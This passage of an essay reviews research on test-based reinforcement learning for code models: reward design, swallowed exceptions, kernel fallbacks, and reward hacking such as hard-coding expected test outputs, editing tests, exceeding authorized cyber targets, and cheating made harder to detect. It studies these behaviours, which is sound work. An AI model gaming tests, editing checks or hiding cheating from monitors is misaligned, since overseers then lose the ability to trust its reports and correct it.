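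SafeSQL has only 339 training tasks, all of one type, so a habit that helps with one probably helps with most. Its results may not generalize to commercial training runs, which mix many kinds of task. The detector could also exaggerate the drop, because it is deliberately cautious and recognizes safe handling of input by rules of thumb. For example, it might report a flaw in a program that converts the input to a number before pasting it into the query, even though an attacker couldn't exploit that. Still, this seems unlikely to account for a drop from 75 programs to 5.

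#### Adding security tests

Yao and colleagues also used security tests in place of the detector as the quality part of the reward. On SafeSQL, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote code without a detected flaw for 89.4% of tasks, compared with 5.9% when trained on the ordinary tests alone. So the damage came from what the ordinary tests did not check, and adding security tests prevented most of it.

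On SecCodePLT+, 47.0% of programs from the model trained with security tests were free of detected flaws, against 82.9% from the model trained with the detector. This comparison favours the second model, because the same detector did the final scoring. But that model also passed more of the ordinary tests (75.6% against 63.4%), which were scored without the detector.

Prompting for maintainable code raised the share of APPS+ programs without maintainability findings from 15.8% to 23.1%, while training with both rewards raised it to 92.3%. A 7-billion-parameter coding model can surely write type annotations, so the small gain from prompting is poor evidence of what it can do. Training on tests alone had barely changed the share, so the model seems to have picked up the habit of omitting annotations from human Python code, where they are optional.

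#### An unrewarded skill that improved

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also compared a model with its own starting checkpoint. The model is a 30-billion-parameter coding agent that repairs bugs in real repositories and writes a test for each repair. A good test accepts correct repairs and rejects wrong ones.

GRPO training on correctness alone, starting from a checkpoint that had already learned from worked examples, raised the share of issues solved at the first attempt from 35.2% to 39.6%. The reward did not depend on the agent's own tests, but those improved slightly too. Of the repairs that those tests accepted, 28.5% were correct, up from 26.8%. On a fixed set of repairs, the tests rejected 78% of the wrong ones, up from 73%, and accepted 74% of the correct ones, up from 72%.

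So a reward for correctness does not damage everything it leaves out. Knowing why a repair is wrong probably helps an agent write both a better repair and a better test, whereas knowing how to prevent SQL injection does not help it retrieve the right rows.

Rewarding the tests directly worked far better. Test precision, the share of accepted repairs that were correct, rose to 41.7%, and the agent solved 43.0% of issues at the first attempt. Mohsin and colleagues gave correctness a weight of 3.0 and let all the other terms together vary by at most 2.6, so a correct repair always earned more than an incorrect one. Robeyns and Aitchison's weights do not guarantee this. When Mohsin and colleagues lowered the weight on correctness, test precision rose a little further, to 43.2%, but the share of issues solved fell to 38.9%.

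### Rewards for quality alone

Training only for quality can produce code that scores well but does nothing, since an empty program has no security holes or badly named variables. Kadam reports that effectively empty output scored 100% on the Maintainability Index, a standard formula for how easy code is to maintain. In early experiments on another dataset, Yao and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for quality learned to write empty programs or only comments.

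In the main experiments, the effect of training on the quality reward alone depended on the size of the model. After this training, 99.8% of the smallest model's APPS+ programs were free of findings, but the share that worked fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share that worked fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%. It wrote programs that both worked and were free of findings for 54.1% of the tasks, compared with 12.1% after training on tests alone. The larger model could already solve most of these problems and mainly had to add annotations, so it had less to gain from writing trivial code.

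Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *PurpCode* when they trained models to write secure code. Their reward was 1 if an answer passed every check and 0 otherwise, and the models learned that "generating no code is always 'secure.'" They changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code. A model still gets a higher average reward by refusing a task if its code for that task would be secure less than 80% of the time.

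The training also included ordinary programming tasks and basic security questions, where refusing earned no reward, and these seem to have limited refusals. On a set of harmless coding requests, the share of secure answers from the 14-billion-parameter version rose from 84.7% immediately before reinforcement learning to 97.3% after it.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) guards against empty code by comparing each new program with the one that the model wrote before this training. The reward falls if the length changes a lot, and a program earns the high security reward only if it also keeps the earlier program's structure. The comparison needs no tests, but a program with a similar structure may still not work. Rewarding similarity could also preserve any clumsy code in the original.

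A quality term can also have no effect. *SecureCodeRL* weighted tests at 0.6 and the analyzer Bandit at 0.4. Bandit found no problems in any program in the pilot evaluation, so every program received the full security score and the term could not affect how the programs ranked.

### Gains that only the analyzer sees

If the same kind of tool both trains and grades a model, the grade may rise by more than the code improves. For example, during reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter version of PurpCode went from 54.7% to 98.4% secure answers on the benchmark CodeLMSec. CodeLMSec uses a different analyzer from the one in the reward, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy the reward's analyzer. But its score on the Python tasks in CWEval, which require a program to both work and be secure, was the same 52.0% before and after reinforcement learning.

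The Python part of CWEval is small, and all the reported scores are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 tasks, so a modest improvement could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the reward did not require the code written for security tasks to work, because the functional tests applied to a separate set of problems.

Kadam tested 29 published techniques for making code more secure on one 31-billion-parameter model, Gemma 4, and found a similar pattern. He compared each technique with picking the best-ranked of about four programs per task. Of the 29 techniques, 23 produced fewer detected flaws than this method, but only 6 scored higher on CWEval.

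Kadam also trained this model and another Gemma model of similar size with a combined reward, after which they triggered about 14 and 15 fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines. The effect on correctness is less clear. On HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, the 31-billion model lost at least 7.7 points, while the other gained 3.7, which is within the margin of error. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam suspects that the loss on HumanEval+ has to do with the benchmark itself, because the models have probably seen it in training and the strongest ones score close to the maximum.

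These results suggest that larger models lose little when a quality term is added to the reward, but they give weaker evidence that the term helps. On measures that did not come from an analyzer, training mostly did no better than picking the best of several programs. Side effects on other kinds of quality are largely unknown across the field, since only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any kind of quality other than the one they targeted.

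### Rewarding similarity to a developer's patch

The reward can also be based on similarity to human code. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to fix bugs without running any tests during reinforcement learning. They collected GitHub bug reports and the patches that developers had merged to fix them. The model wrote its own patch, and the reward was its textual similarity to the developer's, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the answer had the wrong format.

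The similarity score comes from a standard Python function that measures how closely two texts match. It is a crude guide to correctness, because a patch that copies the developer's but writes `<` instead of `<=` scores close to 1 and may not fix the bug. A correct patch that takes another approach may also score poorly. Even so, the trained model solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, which Wei and colleagues describe as the best result at the time for a model under 100 billion parameters. That result partly relied on tests, which the system used to help choose which of 500 patches to submit for each issue.

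This reward depends on things a test suite ignores, such as the size of the change, the names and the error handling. An unnecessary edit lowers the similarity even if every test still passes. The reward also favours copying what the developers did badly, so the model will probably learn their habits rather than the best ones. Wei and colleagues report results for issues solved and general reasoning, so whether the model's patches were cleaner remains open.

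In early experiments, they showed the model only the files the developer had changed, and it learned to edit every file it saw, a bad habit that tests had not caused. They corrected this by also including relevant files that needed no change.

Wei and colleagues' work comes from Meta, and most of Mohsin's co-authors are at Amazon, so companies that build AI models are at least experimenting with rewards for more than passing tests. Both papers report the companies' own measurements on research models with public weights, and neither shows which rewards companies use to train the coding assistants they sell.

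## Swallowed exceptions

Training on Yao and colleagues' tests made unsafe database queries nearly universal, even though the tests did not specifically reward them. It is easier to see how such training could make swallowed exceptions more common, because catching an error can turn a failed test into a passed one.

The sketch below looks up how much a customer owes.

```python
def amount_owed(db, customer_id):
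    try:
        return db.fetch_value(
            "SELECT total_due FROM bills WHERE customer = ?", customer_id)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

An *exception* is Python's signal that something has gone wrong. If nothing catches it, the program stops and prints the line that failed. `except Exception` catches nearly every kind, including those caused by a lost connection, denied permission or a misspelled column name.

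Suppose a customer owes €40 and the connection drops. The function returns 0, just as it does for a customer who has paid everything. If a page for closing accounts called the function, it would close the account and show that nothing is due, and nobody at the company would get an alert. Without the handler, the exception would reach the page's code, which could try again or show a message asking the customer to come back later.

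The tests don't reveal any of this because they use a small database that is always available. It contains one customer who owes €40 and another who owes nothing, and the function returns the right amount for both.

### When catching an error earns reward

If the model misspells `total_due`, every query fails and the function returns 0 for every customer. The test with the paid-up customer passes and the other fails. Without the handler, both would fail.

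| What happens in the test | Exception not caught | Exception caught, 0 returned |
|---|---|---|
| The query works | Pass | Pass |
| The query fails and the test expects 0 | Fail | Pass |
| The query fails and the test expects 40 | Fail | Fail |
| The query fails and the test never checks the result | Fail | Pass |
| The query fails and the test expects an exception | Pass | Fail |

Tests that never check the result are the most common maintainability issue in the "blocker" category of *The State of Code Maintainability*, a report by Sonar, which sells a code analyzer. Such a test confirms only that the code ran without crashing, which a catch-all exception handler nearly guarantees.

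Whether a handler raises the reward also depends on how the reward is calculated. In the misspelling example, the handler raises the share of tests passed from none to half, but a reward that requires every test to pass stays at zero. Under that reward, a handler helps only if the default is right in every test that triggers an error. This can happen when a task asks for the length of the shortest route, or 0 if there is no route. A program that crashes when there is no route passes the tests if it catches the crash and returns 0.

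Catching an error helps a program's score most when the error would otherwise stop the whole run. A program that reads 20 cases from one file and crashes on the third has answered only two (10%), but if it catches the error and moves on, it may answer 19 (95%). Test frameworks usually run each test separately, which removes much of this advantage, though an error while loading a file can still cause every test that needs the file to fail.

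All these gains come from programs with bugs. Suppose 20% of a model's programs raise an unplanned exception, and returning a default value would pass the tests in a tenth of those. Catching every exception then adds 2 percentage points to the pass rate. If the model improves until only 2% of its programs raise one, the same tenth adds 0.2 points. The incentive is strongest on tasks that are hard for the model. But a handler doesn't lower a working program's reward unless a test expects an exception, so the reward may never remove a habit the model picked up earlier.

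### The case for blaming reinforcement learning

In an October post, Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that language models "are mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He illustrated this with a satirical function that divides two numbers with absurd caution. He suspected that something in the labs' reinforcement learning was the cause, though he said he didn't know what they were doing, and jokingly asked for better rewards "in cases of exceptions". One programmer replied that all the recent major models behave this way and even insert fake values so that a function can never fail.

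These are impressions from people who use the models a lot, and they give no counts. Programmers usually support them by arguing that training penalizes failures a computer can easily detect, such as crashes and failed tests. An exception handler that returns a default value can turn a crash or failed test into a failure that is harder to detect. The same argument applies to related habits, such as checking whether an object has an attribute it always has, or supplying a default for a dictionary entry that should never be missing.

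A second argument comes from comparing early and newer models. Early models learned from human code and then from human ratings, and they wrote clear code that often didn't work. Newer models earn reward only if their code runs correctly the first time, with no chance to debug it. They lose the whole reward for a bug but almost none of it for an unnecessary check.

This explains clutter better than it explains hidden errors. By the covariance argument, the checks would spread only if they were also correlated with passing. This second argument applies mainly to training in which the model gets a single attempt, because a coding agent that can run its program and read the error message benefits from letting errors appear, at least until it submits the final version.

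### Fallbacks in training for faster code

The most direct evidence comes from training models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave models working code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and asked for a faster replacement in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its processors. Incorrect answers scored 0, and correct ones scored 0.3 plus the speedup, which is the original running time divided by the new one.

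In early experiments, small models, including one with 7 billion parameters, often cheated by reusing the PyTorch code. Sometimes they copied it outright, and sometimes they wrapped the code in a try-except statement. If the PyTorch version is the fallback, the answer is right even when the new kernel crashes. The fallback also runs at about the original speed, so the program scores up to about 1.3.

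GRPO strongly reinforces such an answer. Baronio and colleagues sampled 16 answers per task in their single-attempt training. If 15 of them fail and one passes by falling back on PyTorch, that one gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. Baronio and colleagues give essentially the same explanation, that when a task is too hard for the model, the cheating answers are probably the only ones to earn any reward.

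They first switched to a more capable model, with 32 billion parameters. It still left the operations most worth speeding up in PyTorch, so they also gave a reward of zero to any answer that used PyTorch's functions. Both limited capability and training contributed to the problem, since the small model was too weak to earn the reward legitimately and training then rewarded it for falling back.

They also tried giving partial reward for kernels that merely compiled or ran. The model then optimized for that partial reward and produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. CodeRL's extra penalty for crashes creates the same kind of incentive.

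The experiment shows that a reward based on correctness and speed can reinforce an error handler. It doesn't show how often the models wrote handlers before training. Its fallback also supplied the right answer, whereas the 0 in `amount_owed` is wrong. Fallbacks also turn up in stronger models. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), a report on similar training, lists six ways the model cheated. One is "ghost optimization", where the new code never runs and the program always uses the original operation.

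### Other explanations

Models may have learned to swallow exceptions from code written by people. Beginners often silence an error to get a program running, and tutorials shorten error handling to keep examples simple. Catching an error and continuing is also sometimes correct. For example, a program that sends a newsletter to a thousand addresses should continue if one address fails, as long as it reports the failure.

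Another explanation is that models are trained on the approval of inexpert users. An experienced programmer may well object to `return 0` in an error handler, but a user who cannot read the code judges it by running it, and sees a crash as a failure and a page showing 0 as a success. If laboratories train on such judgments, they reward hidden errors in much the same cases as training on a weak test suite would, so the two explanations predict nearly the same code.

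A lack of ability could also play a part, because raising a useful error takes more knowledge of the project than returning a default such as 0. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes a case in which Qwen 2.5 Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, had to add error handling to existing code. A failed web request should have raised the project's own type of exception, with the server's message and status code. The model put the check in the right place and chose the right exception, but it made up the names it used to read the message and status code, so the program did not compile.

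The order in which agents work might also matter. *Early error handling gives away an agent*, an essay by a programmer who has reviewed thousands of agent-written changes, says that agents add handlers and fallbacks before anyone has seen which errors occur. The essay links this to benchmarks that check whether a patch passes tests but not whether another engineer can safely change the code six months later. This is one reviewer's opinion, and benchmarks are not the same as training rewards.

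### What the measurements compare

No published study seems to have counted swallowed exceptions before and after training on tests alone, so the claim that this training made commercial models hide errors is plausible but has not been shown directly. The kernel experiments show something close to the proposed mechanism, but the measurements of everyday code cannot separate the effect of this training from other causes.

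#### Error masking in company code

The figure based on the most data comes from GitClear, which sells tools for analysing developers' work. GitClear and another company, GitKraken, analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), error masking was 47% higher in 2026 than in "the base year". The article does not name that year, but it is probably 2023.

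GitClear measures the density of blocks that catch exceptions, "safe navigation" operators, and stubbed methods that suppress signs of unexpected input. A safe navigation operator returns an empty value instead of raising an error when an object is missing. Programmers also use all three for good reasons. For example, a catch block may record the error and raise it again. It is unclear from LeadDev's description whether GitClear excludes such blocks.

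The 47% rise is measured between periods across all commits (saved sets of changes), a quarter of which are AI-assisted. If all commits were the same size and the other three quarters had not changed, the AI-assisted ones would need nearly three times the base-year density to account for the whole rise. That is possible, but changes in programming languages, the mix of projects or people's own habits could account for some of it.

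Comparing AI users with other developers would not answer the question either, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), an earlier GitClear report by the company's chief executive, has a section on how heavy AI users differ from their colleagues.

LeadDev reports that error masking rose year after year, but gives only the overall increase. Yearly figures could hint at the cause. A steady rise from 2023 would point to the spread of AI tools or to older habits, while a jump in 2025 would better fit the growth of test-based training. Harding argues in the article that working out which inputs a function might receive takes time and tokens, so models take the shortcut of writing code that never raises an error. He adds that AI tends to write code that nobody will label a defect. That tendency could equally come from training on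 tests or from training on people's approval.

CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, reports the opposite fault. In its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*, gaps in error handling, including missing checks for empty values and missing guardrails, were nearly twice as common in AI pull requests (proposed changes to a project) as in human ones. Both companies could be right if models guard against unlikely errors and miss likely ones. But the CodeRabbit figure gives little support to the claim that models are simply too cautious, and because it compares AI with people, it cannot show what any stage of training did.

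#### A missing column

Comparing older and newer models addresses the question more directly. In *AI coding assistants are getting worse*, a guest article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Twiss (2026) gave several versions of ChatGPT a program that used a column missing from its table of data, and asked for a fix. No change to the code can supply the missing data, so a good answer points out that the column isn't there. Older versions tended to point this out or add defensive checks. Twiss complains that newer assistants fail silently, writing code that runs without errors but gives subtly wrong results.

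The older versions also wrote checks, so defensive code may not be a new problem. A check can report the missing column or hide the error by filling in a number. A count like GitClear's could miss this difference, which Twiss's test captures.

The test is weak evidence about training, though. It was small and used one deliberately impossible request. Twiss also believes that quality levelled off during 2025 and then began to slip, roughly when test-based training became a large stage of training. But successive versions of ChatGPT also differ in their data, size and preference training. An impossible request also tests whether a model will contradict the user, and training on users' approval could easily make it less willing to do so.

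#### Pull requests and a baseline

Academic research on agents' pull requests has grown quickly, but few studies seem to examine exception handling. The overview in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) covers studies of how large the changes are, how reviewers respond, whether projects accept the changes and what happens to them afterwards. For instance, agents' pull requests are smaller and more localized than people's. These studies mostly compare agents with people, so even counting exception handlers in the same data could not isolate the effect of training on tests.

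The blog post *What 220,000 Pull Requests Reveal About Where Coding Agents Actually Excel* (2026) summarizes three studies from July 2026 and reports large gaps in test coverage, particularly around error handling. Such gaps would make swallowed exceptions easier to miss, but they are not evidence of how often agents write them.

*A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) counted try-catch blocks in human reference solutions and in code by two fairly small models. It found them in about 3% of the human solutions, 1% of those by Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, and 3% of those by the version with 7 billion. These models caught exceptions no more often than people did, which counts against the idea that every language model overuses handlers because of the human code it learned from. However, the study counted all handlers, including sensible ones, and its tasks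 rarely called for any.

Yao and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-Coder but did not report on error handlers. Counting the handlers that return a default in their models' code, before and after training on tests alone, would provide the comparison missing from all these measurements.

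## Code written to fit the tests

Exception handlers often have a legitimate use, but it is hard to think of one for the first function below, which reports whether a year is a leap year.

```python
def is_leap_year_fitted(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)

def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Suppose the tests check 1900 and 2023, which were not leap years, and 2000 and 2024, which were. Both functions pass. The first has only 2000 and 2024 in its list, so it is wrong about every other leap year, including 2028. The second applies the calendar's rule and works for any year.

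Special-casing is more directly linked to the reward than unsafe queries or catch-all handlers are, because a list of expected answers passes the tests and has no other use. Ignorance of the task is also a poor explanation for such code. To write the list, the model has to read the tests and see which years should give True, and a model that can do this very likely knows what a leap year is.

The model needs access to the inputs used for scoring. If the trainer scores the code on other years, the first function will usually fail. But competition problems include a few examples in their statements, and coding agents can often open the test files of the project they are working on.

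Ability can still matter, as a third version of the function shows.

```python
def is_leap_year_patched(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900
```

A model that did not know the rule for century years might write only the first half, see the test for 1900 fail, and add an exception for 1900. The result passes all four tests but is wrong about 2100. A model that knew the rule would have had no reason to special-case. A forum post by Taucher (2025) quotes Anthropic's names for the two habits. Writing solutions that directly output the expected values is "hard-coding", and writing insufficiently general solutions is "special-casing". In its wider sense, special-casing covers both.

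How often a model special-cases therefore depends on two things, roughly as follows:

share of tasks with special-cased code = share the model cannot solve properly × share of those where it then fits the code to the tests.

If a model gets stuck on 40% of its tasks and fits the code to the tests in half of those, 20% of its programs are special-cased. A stronger model with the same habit that gets stuck on only 10% of tasks would special-case 5%. The flaw shrinks by three quarters, although the model's tendency when stuck hasn't changed. (The formula leaves out models that take the shortcut without trying to solve the task.)

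Test-based training can reinforce that tendency. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a hard task. Two are fitted to the tests and pass, while only one of the six honest attempts passes. GRPO gives the three passing programs an advantage of +1.29 and the five failures −0.77. A task that every attempt solves has no effect under GRPO, so it stops rewarding test-fitting once a model can solve it reliably. But trainers then have reason to replace it with a harder task, so training may reward test-fitting in a stronger model as often as it did in its predecessor.

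### Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic described the problem in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the document that reports its tests of the model. In agentic tools like Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the model occasionally wrote special cases that returned the expected test values directly, or changed the tests to match its code. It typically did so after failing several times to write a general solution, for example because the edge cases were difficult or the tests contradicted each other. It often labelled the special cases in its code comments.

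Anthropic also wrote that the behaviour "emerged as a result of 'reward hacking' during reinforcement learning training", where *reward hacking* means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. This is compatible with the statement above, which suggests a capability gap, if training taught the model the habit and failure triggers it.

Anthropic's view of the cause deserves some weight because the company knows what reward it used and has checkpoints that outsiders lack. It also had little to gain from blaming its own training. But the card doesn't report rates from before and after the reinforcement learning, so readers can't check the diagnosis themselves.

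The card also shows that a developer can easily miss the flaw. Testing with users did not reveal it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts. Anthropic then changed the training and says this significantly reduced special-casing in typical use, but again gives no figures. It advised customers who still had the problem to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files.

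### Tests that contradict the task

Measuring the tendency by itself requires tasks on which every model gets stuck. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests of existing ones so that a program can pass only by violating the description. The ideal score is therefore 0%. In the leap-year example, the description would stay the same, but a test would require the program to report 2023 as a leap year.

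The benchmark has two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of a single test. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the tests contradict each other as well as the description. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the new tests on the original human fix and on the unchanged code, and dropped any task where either passed.

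In the main experiments, the models could read and edit the tests and submit several times, with feedback on failures. The instructions told them not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were inconsistent with the description.

Many models passed anyway. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Models cheated much less on the LiveCodeBench problems, which ask for a single function. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of those.

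Stronger models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that does not reason before it answers, cheated very rarely, and Zhong and colleagues had only 13 of its transcripts to classify for the conflicting tasks. Lack of skill does not explain this well, because changing a test takes very little skill. Anthropic's models showed the opposite pattern, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheating less than the older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

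Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier, which is not what one might expect from Anthropic's account. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the codebase, which takes longer to gain in a difficult task. Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks modestly, from 33% to 38%. Most of the cheating therefore did not depend on a rejected submission, although the agents could also have seen their code fail by running the tests themselves before submitting.

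These rates include other kinds of cheating besides special-casing. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of changing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods on those tasks and mostly special-cased on the one-off tasks. The rates may also include honest mistakes. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 gave priority to an outdated setting it was supposed to replace, citing backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

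Impossible tasks are also unusual. Programmers sometimes find that the test is right and the description is out of date, in which case it is sensible to follow the test. This is a weak excuse in the main experiments because the instructions are strict, but it would be a better one in everyday use.

#### What instructions change

On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of the problems when told only to follow the description and leave the tests alone. When they were also told to stop at a flawed test and not to tailor the code to it, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The choice of instructions did not significantly affect scores on the original problems.

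GPT-5 nearly always noticed the contradiction and reported it when told to, which is strong evidence that it did not lack the ability to do so on these problems. This does not show whether the habit came from test rewards or was inherited.

Instructions had less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, where stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting models end the task by flagging it for a person worked better. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Perhaps OpenAI's models had given less weight to the instruction to stop than to the demand for another submission, but the experiment does not test this.

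Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved the models' performance and stopped them from editing the tests. It did not stop special-casing, because the models could still see the expected outputs.

Commercial agents cheat on tests too. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for this behaviour, reports explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

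### Rates in later models

Anthropic has its own set of impossible coding tasks, but its published results are not a consistent series. According to the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the figures first published for "Claude Code Impossible Tasks" in May 2025 were wrong, and Anthropic did not correct them there until September, although the right ones had appeared in August with Claude Opus 4.1.

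Summaries of later system cards give rates for three 2026 models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes, covers Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the technology site All Things How covers Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic ran each model with and without a prompt that discouraged cheating.

| Model | Cheating rate, no such prompt | Cheating rate, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
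| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Without the prompt, there is no clear progress. All the figures are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per model. If the samples were that small, the difference between 45% and 37.5% would be three attempts and could easily be chance. With the prompt, the rate fell by two thirds from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. That would be a drop from 15 attempts in 40 to 5, which is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic seems to have made the model better at obeying an instruction not to cheat, but no less likely to cheat without one.

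These figures are not directly comparable with those from *ImpossibleBench*, where Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50%, because the tasks, prompts and tools all differ. The series is also hard to extend to newer models. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has sections on "lazy investigation" and uncritically reporting flawed results, but none on reward hacking or impossible coding tasks.

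#### GPT-5.6 Sol

The clearest sign that more capable models still behave this way comes from METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

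When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mainly on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

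METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Based on other benchmarks, METR thought the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

METR detected cheating in a higher share of the model's attempts than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, so the rate includes more than special-casing. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The approval requirement is also less of a concern here because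 the finding is unflattering to OpenAI.

Models are most likely to fail on the long tasks, so METR's result fits the idea that they cheat when stuck. The usual scoring may underrate the model, since it could perhaps have solved some of the tasks honestly. But GPT-5.6 Sol can do work that takes a person hours, and it still cheated more than weaker models. Its greater ability meant that it got stuck on longer tasks, but did not remove the tendency to cheat.

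#### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its next flagship model, reported a large improvement on a different test. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48.2% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0.0%.

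A model can stay within an authorized target without writing general code, so the zero is little direct evidence about special-casing. It does show that a model's response to an impossible task can change a great deal from one release to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better behaviour to changes that range from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. The card also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are in a test. OpenAI expanded this caution a few days after publication.

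### Scale or countermeasures

Models of similar strength from different developers cheat at very different rates, which suggests that ability alone does not determine the tendency to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared frontier models on coding and other tasks and found the highest rates of cheating in xAI's Grok 4 and the lowest in Claude models. It also reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. This result is the closest to the before-and-after comparison missing from Anthropic's account, and it is good evidence that cheating is an artifact of optimization. However, this evidence is not specific to rewards for passing tests, because training for reasoning usually includes other tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

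Habit inherited from human code is the weakest explanation for code written to fit the tests. Pretraining data probably contains some code that special-cases tests, for instance from students trying to get past an automatic marker, but people who write software for use have little reason to produce it. GPT-4.1 also cheated very rarely in *ImpossibleBench*, which suggests that learning from human code and human preferences is not enough to make a model cheat often, though OpenAI has not disclosed exactly how it trained that model.

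The capability gap partly explains when models special-case. Newer models get stuck less often on ordinary tasks, so their users should see less special-cased code even if developers do nothing about it. Scale is a poor explanation for a stuck model's tendency to cheat. Ability rose with almost every release, while the tendency rose in some cases, fell in others, and stayed level from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 except when a prompt discouraged cheating. It fell where developers say they intervened. After Anthropic changed its training in response to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its next models cheated less in *ImpossibleBench*. OpenAI changed its grading before GPT-6 Astra. Both cases compare finished products that differ in many other ways, and neither company has published a version trained without the countermeasures. These comparisons make developers' choices a more likely cause of the improvement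 than scale, but they don't show how much each choice contributed.

How well a countermeasure works in training depends on how much cheating the developer can detect. Suppose a program that passes by cheating scores 1 if the detector misses it and −*p* if the detector catches it, and an honest failure scores 0. If the detector catches a share *d* of the cheating, cheating earns on average

(1 − *d*) − *d* × *p*,

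which is below the score for an honest failure only if *p* is greater than (1 − *d*) / *d*. Merely cancelling the reward (*p* = 0) is never enough unless the detector catches everything. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in transcripts of their SWE-bench tasks, the models caught between 42% and 65% of it. At 42%, the penalty would have to be about 1.4 times as large as the reward for passing, and at 65% a little over half as large.

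Even with a large enough penalty, cheating that the detector misses earns more reward than cheating it catches. Training could then replace obvious special-casing with a kind that is harder to recognize, and the measured rate of special-casing would fall by more than the real rate. METR raised a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, and wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less visible misbehavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

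## Patches larger than the bug requires

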